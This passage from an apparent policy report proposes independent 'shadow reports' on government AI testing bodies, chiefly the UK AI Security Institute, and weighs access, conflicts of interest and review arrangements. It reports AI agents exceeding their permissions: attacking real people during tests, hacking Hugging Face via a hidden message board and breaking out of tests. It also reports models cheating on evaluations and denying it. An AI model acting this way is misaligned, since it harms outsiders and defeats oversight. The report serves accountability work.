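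Shadow reports on the institutes could adapt the scorecards' method. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies from public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. A similar panel could ask all ten members of the network whether they publish their agreements with developers, or how they decide what to withhold. Commercial testers are better placed to repeat an institute's measurements on released models, because they already run large sets of tests on each new one. Some of the groups that could write shadow reports also work with the institutes, so they would have conflicts of interest.

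### Openings in late 2026

Two international initiatives in November 2026 made outside scrutiny of AI a subject for governments, though neither set up a review of AI institutes.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the document has no deadlines or common risk limits, and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves about as much room as the corruption convention's instruction to "consider" a measure, because a company can skip a test and say that it didn't think one was appropriate.

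Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Negotiations have not yet begun, and "independent oversight" could easily come to mean oversight of companies by governments. NGOs that want it to cover governments' own testers would need to ask before anyone drafts the text. They have spent more than a decade trying to get into the corruption convention review, whose rules states fixed in 2009.

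The network offers a smaller opportunity, which may be easier to use. Its members plan to agree on further best practices, particularly for testing AI agents, and they have already let civil society organisations attend one meeting. France and Canada belong to the network and have signed the Paris Call, so they are natural governments to approach first. An NGO could ask them to propose that members publish how far they follow the network's guidance, starting with Canada, whose institute has already argued that evaluators should be open.

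## Writing and using a shadow report on an AI institute

Nobody seems to have written a shadow report comparing an AI institute's record with its promises and asked the institute to respond. People have done parts of this before in AI, mostly in work on companies, but the steps described here are largely proposals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a good first subject because it publishes a lot about its work.

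### Promises and questions

An NGO writing for the Universal Periodic Review (UPR) can start from the recommendations its government accepted last time. AISI has never been through such a review, so a group has to start from AISI's mandate and public promises. Some of the most useful are in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI posted in October 2024. In it, AISI wrote that outside evaluators often have legitimacy because they are independent and have no conflicts of interest. AISI also described a kind of preregistration, in which it approves the experiments and a draft report, including the headline statements it expects to make, before it starts work on a model. AISI presented the post as the start of a conversation and may have changed its practice since, so a fair group would first check whether AISI still works this way.

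In July 2026, AISI's agents acted against real people. AISI had made security changes by October, and it promised further steps. According to its *Incident Report*, it was auditing past tests for similar behaviour and intended to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review.

The US institute's mandate alone is a poor standard for judging its work. NIST (2026) listed supporting the adoption of American AI among its aims, and an evaluation biased toward American models could serve that aim. When the institute evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". The measurements may well support his claim, but a group should check. A better standard is the institute's draft guidance on benchmark tests, which it opened to public comment in early 2026, according to Executive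 Gov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.

The next step is to turn each promise into a question that the institute can answer with a date, a number or a document. For example, a group could ask when AISI approved the draft report for its April test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and what expected results the draft contained. It would learn more from this than from asking whether AISI is independent, which AISI would probably answer with a general statement.

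AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and hadn't revisited that decision quickly enough as models improved. A group could ask who made the decision and when anyone last reviewed it before July. It could also ask how many test results remain unpublished. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had tested more than 30 models by December 2025 and until then had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

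### Twelve claims from five reports

Outsiders can check more of AISI's published findings than one might expect. The table takes twelve main claims from five evaluation reports that AISI published on its own between April and September 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* supplies the first five claims. The cheating study is *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, and the claim about admissions comes from Constantin's article about it. For the other three reports, the table uses the headline findings in AISI's list of blog posts.

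| Subject | Claim | What an outsider needs to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | Solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks | Records |
| Mythos Preview | First model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts | Records |
| Mythos Preview | Completed 22 of the 32 steps on average | Records |
| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 came second, with 16 steps | Released models |
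| Mythos Preview | The simulations are easier than real networks, partly because nobody defends them | Public documents |
| GPT-5.5 | One of the strongest models AISI has tested at hacking | Released models |
| GPT-5.5 | Second model to finish one of the simulated attacks | Released models |
| Open-weight models | Two recent ones match closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier | Released models |
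| Open-weight models | The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 | Released models |
| Cheating | Models cheated in all of AISI's capability evaluations | Records |
| Cheating | Most models did not admit it when asked | Released models |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attacks software suppliers without permission, in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models | Released models |

An outsider could check one claim against public documents and seven by testing released models. Checking the other four would require records from AISI or the developer. Another reader might sort one or two claims differently, but an outsider could probably examine about two-thirds of them.

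An outsider could usually check the seven claims about released models only approximately. Repeating a test exactly requires AISI's own tasks, which AISI has reason to withhold because developers could train models on them. AISI also runs some tests with the developers' filters against misuse switched off, so an outsider using the public version might get a refusal and wrongly conclude that the model lacked the skill.

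Three of the four claims that need records are about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because it considered the model too powerful. Outsiders are therefore least able to check AISI's work on the models where a mistake could matter most. The count covers only claims that AISI chose to publish, and testing released models won't reveal what AISI left out.

Even when the records are secret, a group can check whether the published numbers support the conclusions people draw from them. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 7 to 65 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). If the two versions were equally good, a gap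 at least that large would appear about 37 per cent of the time. The newer version also finished a second simulation that the earlier one had failed to finish, which is somewhat better evidence of progress.

Comparing institutes also takes little work. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts that model about eight months behind the frontier, while the UK's AISI found that it matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Both could be right, because NIST's figure covers a range of abilities and AISI's covers only hacking. A group could ask both institutes to explain the difference.

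Outsiders already test released models. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a security startup, launched a public tracker of its own safety tests, which compares how often different companies' AI agents cheat. The tracker can't reproduce AISI's cheating study, which used AISI's own tasks, but a group could run similar tests to see whether the results are similar to AISI's.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has written something close to a shadow report using only documents. It collected the public evidence on Mythos Preview's hacking abilities to check whether Anthropic had exaggerated them. The same method would work for checking an institute's claims.

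### Getting at the records

AISI is part of a government department, so Britain's freedom of information law covers it. A request could produce dates, costs and the number of models tested. It's much less likely to produce test logs, because the law has exemptions for national security and commercial interests.

Confidential agreements with developers are the first obstacle. Developers give AISI access to unreleased models on the understanding that it will protect their secrets, and a careless review could make them stop. But a reviewer doesn't need the model to judge whether AISI followed its procedures. They could answer most questions from the approved test plan, the log of runs and the findings AISI sent to the developer. Future agreements could let a named reviewer read these documents under the same duty of confidence that binds AISI's staff. The US institute has renegotiated its agreements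 with OpenAI and Anthropic, so such terms can change.

AISI could also make its preregistration checkable without revealing its test plans at the time. When it approves a plan, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document. Anyone who later received the plan could recompute the code and see whether AISI had changed the document. This would take almost no effort, but it would work only if AISI eventually released the plan, at least to a reviewer.

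State secrets are harder to deal with, because some tests draw on intelligence about attackers or describe how to make weapons. Britain has a precedent in its Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer outside government who has security clearance, reads secret material and publishes reports. A cleared reviewer of AISI could publish the main findings and give the rest to a parliamentary committee. AISI already controls access through named lists of staff who need to know about a particular test, so it could add the reviewer to a list. The public would still have to trust the reviewer about the secret findings.

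Governments may also worry that outsiders will leak secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up a large bill, and in May attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information. The best safeguard is to have reviewers read the files in AISI's offices, on AISI's machines, and take away only notes that AISI has checked for secrets.

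Few people are qualified to do such a review, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) employs many of them. It calls itself the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them, which a long review could easily do. But an experienced auditor could handle the many questions about dates and procedures, and the technical part may need only a small team. Three people carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face over several days.

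### Authors with ties

Many of the organisations best able to write a shadow report on AISI have ties to it or to the developers whose models it tests. METR is the most important case. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's incident, so METR's planned review could affect how blame is divided between the model and the people who ran the test. But METR depends on Anthropic for access. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR researchers can use Anthropic's internal systems much as its employees do. Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate four other incidents involving its models.

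Irregular, a commercial evaluator, also has ties to both sides. It has published research with AISI on how much computing power is needed for hacking tests. It also worked with Anthropic on tests in which, according to Forkast, Anthropic's models hacked three organisations. Irregular knows a lot about how such tests go wrong, but would find it awkward to criticise AISI for a similar failure.

AISI's funding also creates ties. It funded Epoch AI to interview researchers about automating AI research, and in February 2026 it announced funding for 60 alignment projects through a programme that it and its partners had increased to £27 million. Some of the recipients would be natural reviewers of AISI. Donors rarely fund shadow reports in rich countries, so groups there may find such money hard to refuse.

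AISI has ties to the companies whose models it tests. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by AISI's director, describes agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and a partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications. These arrangements probably make AISI's tests better, but they also mean that it may have to report a flaw in a model soon after publishing research with the company that made it.

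A proposal by Cavanaugh and Camilleri could make the problem worse. They want AISI to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers and to help set the requirements some of those firms would have to meet for government work. This might well produce more qualified testers, but it would also give the firms a commercial reason not to annoy AISI.

A group with ties to the organisation it examines won't necessarily go easy on it. METR's investigators found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated the Hugging Face hack on an unauthorised message board. The AI blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found their account far more revealing than OpenAI's own, which had left most of the important questions unanswered. That is only one reader's verdict, but it's what one would hope for from a parallel report.

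Excluding everyone with a tie would leave few people who know how to test an advanced model, so disclosure is a better minimum. Authors could publish:

- all money and free services they received from AI institutes or developers in the past three years, with the share of their income
- any access to models, data or offices that the public doesn't have, and who can withdraw it
- which contributors have worked for an institute or a developer in that time, or are applying to
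- who read the draft, and what the authors changed at their request
- anything they agreed not to publish.

Disclosing a tie doesn't remove it. A group that would lose most of its work without one developer's cooperation should leave the questions about that developer to a co-author who doesn't depend on the developer. The institute should publish the same information about any reviewer it hires.

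### Readers and the institute's reply

No other state is reviewing AISI, so anyone writing a shadow report on it has to choose who will read it. One obvious reader is the House of Commons committee that questioned AISI's access to models in 2024. A committee member needs a page with three questions for the minister. Another institute in the international network would want the methods and data so it could repeat a test.

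In the United States, Congress already hears from outside evaluators. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) records the evidence that METR's president gave to a subcommittee about the behaviour of AI agents. A senator could use a similar hearing to ask about the government's tests. The US institute also invites comments on its guidance, and until 22 February 2027 NIST is taking comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much AI helps people do something. A group could use its comment to point out where the institute's own evaluations fall short of the draft.

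Before publishing, the writers should give the institute about two weeks to correct errors and point out dangerous details, but they should keep the final say over the text. The AI Evaluator Forum has asked that evaluators inside AI companies control what they publish, and people who review governments need the same freedom.

A shadow report could end with five numbered findings and ask the institute to accept, reject or decline to discuss each one, with a reason. An institute that declined to discuss a finding should say whether it was protecting a developer's secrets or national security. AISI has no duty to answer, but it has published several accounts of its July incident and might not want to leave five specific findings unanswered. The group that wrote the report should publish any reply in full and record any refusal with its date.

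### Periodic reports and incident reports

The UPR's cycle of four and a half years would be far too slow for reviewing AI institutes. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent then scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. A test that is demanding when a UPR cycle starts might be trivial long before it ends.

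AISI's own forecasts have also gone out of date quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Two models then beat the faster trend. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the length of the hacking tasks AI agents can complete would grow nearly 2,900-fold over a single UPR cycle. The trend may not last that long, but people planning a review shouldn't assume it will stop soon.

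METR has proposed that AI companies track incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or checking the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, broke out of tests or faked results. Governments could require similar investigations when something goes wrong at their own institutes.

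AISI's incident shows how quickly outsiders would have to work. The agents' unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July and disclosed them on 4 August. The independent developer Willison (2026) commented on its technical report the next day. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that some commentators questioned whether such incidents were a stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools. Prompt confirmation from an outsider could have eased that suspicion. But METR doesn't seem to have published a review by early December, two months after AISI resumed most of its testing.

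The other accounts of the incident came from organisations directly involved in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. This is consistent with AISI's total of ten such runs, one of which involved an OpenAI model. AISI (2026) published a second investigation on 23 October, the same day as Anthropic. The agreement is reassuring, but it is not independent confirmation, because both organisations were describing the same AISI tests.

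Both October investigations concentrated on the model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's investigation, describes simulations that recreated the situation. Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting weren't real. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models, and outsiders could try to reproduce that finding. But experiments on models can't establish whether AISI's managers should have approved the test, or why its monitoring took three days to catch the agents. To answer those questions, an independent reviewer would have to interview staff and read the risk assessments.

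Like other fire alarms, reports triggered by incidents would miss problems that nobody notices or admits to, such as a botched test that made a dangerous model look safe. And if critics wrote about AISI only after it disclosed a failure, it would have a reason to disclose less.

An annual report would avoid some of this, because it would come out whether or not anything had gone wrong. It would suit things that change slowly, such as how AISI plans tests, which results it withholds and who funds its reviewers. For findings about a particular model, a group should publish within weeks, while the model is still in use. The group could also announce in advance which events would prompt an extra report, such as harm to outsiders, the loss of a major developer's cooperation or the withdrawal of a published result. AISI would then know that the group hadn't timed its extra reports to embarrass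 the institute.

### Three arrangements

A group can write an unofficial shadow report when there is no review to submit it to. Governments could instead set up a review of AI institutes and give outsiders a right to submit evidence, or an institute could commission an outside reviewer. The table compares the three options.

| | Unofficial report | Right to submit to a review | Commissioned reviewer |
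| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice so far | Common for companies, rare for institutes | None for institutes | METR for Anthropic; AISI has announced a review |
| Access to records | Only what the institute releases | None for authors; reviewers might have some | Potentially wide |
| Who chooses the questions | Authors | Authors, within the review's rules | Institute and reviewer |
| Who must answer | Nobody | Depends on the rules | Depends on the contract |
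| Earliest start | Now | After governments agree on a review | Once both sides sign |
| Main weakness | Easy to ignore | Reviewing governments may go easy | Institute picks its own judge |

Unofficial reports are the best place to start. Nobody needs permission to write them, and they could cover eight of the twelve claims in the five AISI reports, at least roughly. Their authors can also ask questions that an institute would never put in a contract. But an unofficial report can't settle a dispute about an unreleased model.

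A commissioned reviewer could see internal material if the contract allows it. Anthropic's agreement with METR, a useful precedent, gives METR wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. An institute could offer similar access and still control the result by choosing a friendly reviewer or a narrow scope. To prevent this, a parliamentary committee could choose the reviewer from a list of qualified candidates, and the institute could publish the contract and pay the full fee in advance. The reviewer should decide what to publish, with cuts only for security reasons, and should say how much was cut.

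A right to submit shadow reports will be worth having if governments ever review each other's AI institutes, because it would bring outsiders' evidence, on a fixed schedule, to people with the authority to question an institute. Its value would depend on details that have mattered in corruption reviews, such as who controls the final text and whether reviewers have to meet their critics. Governments could take years to agree on these details. The international network could try a small version sooner by having two members examine how a third tested one released model and inviting outsiders to send in their own results.

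AISI could combine the first and third arrangements without waiting for other governments. It could require any reviewer it commissions to read the unofficial reports on the same subject and check their main findings against AISI's records. If a group had questioned the 73 per cent score for Mythos Preview, for example, the reviewer could check the logs and report publicly whether the score was right, without revealing the tasks. METR's review of the July incident would be a good place to try this, if the review's scope is still open.
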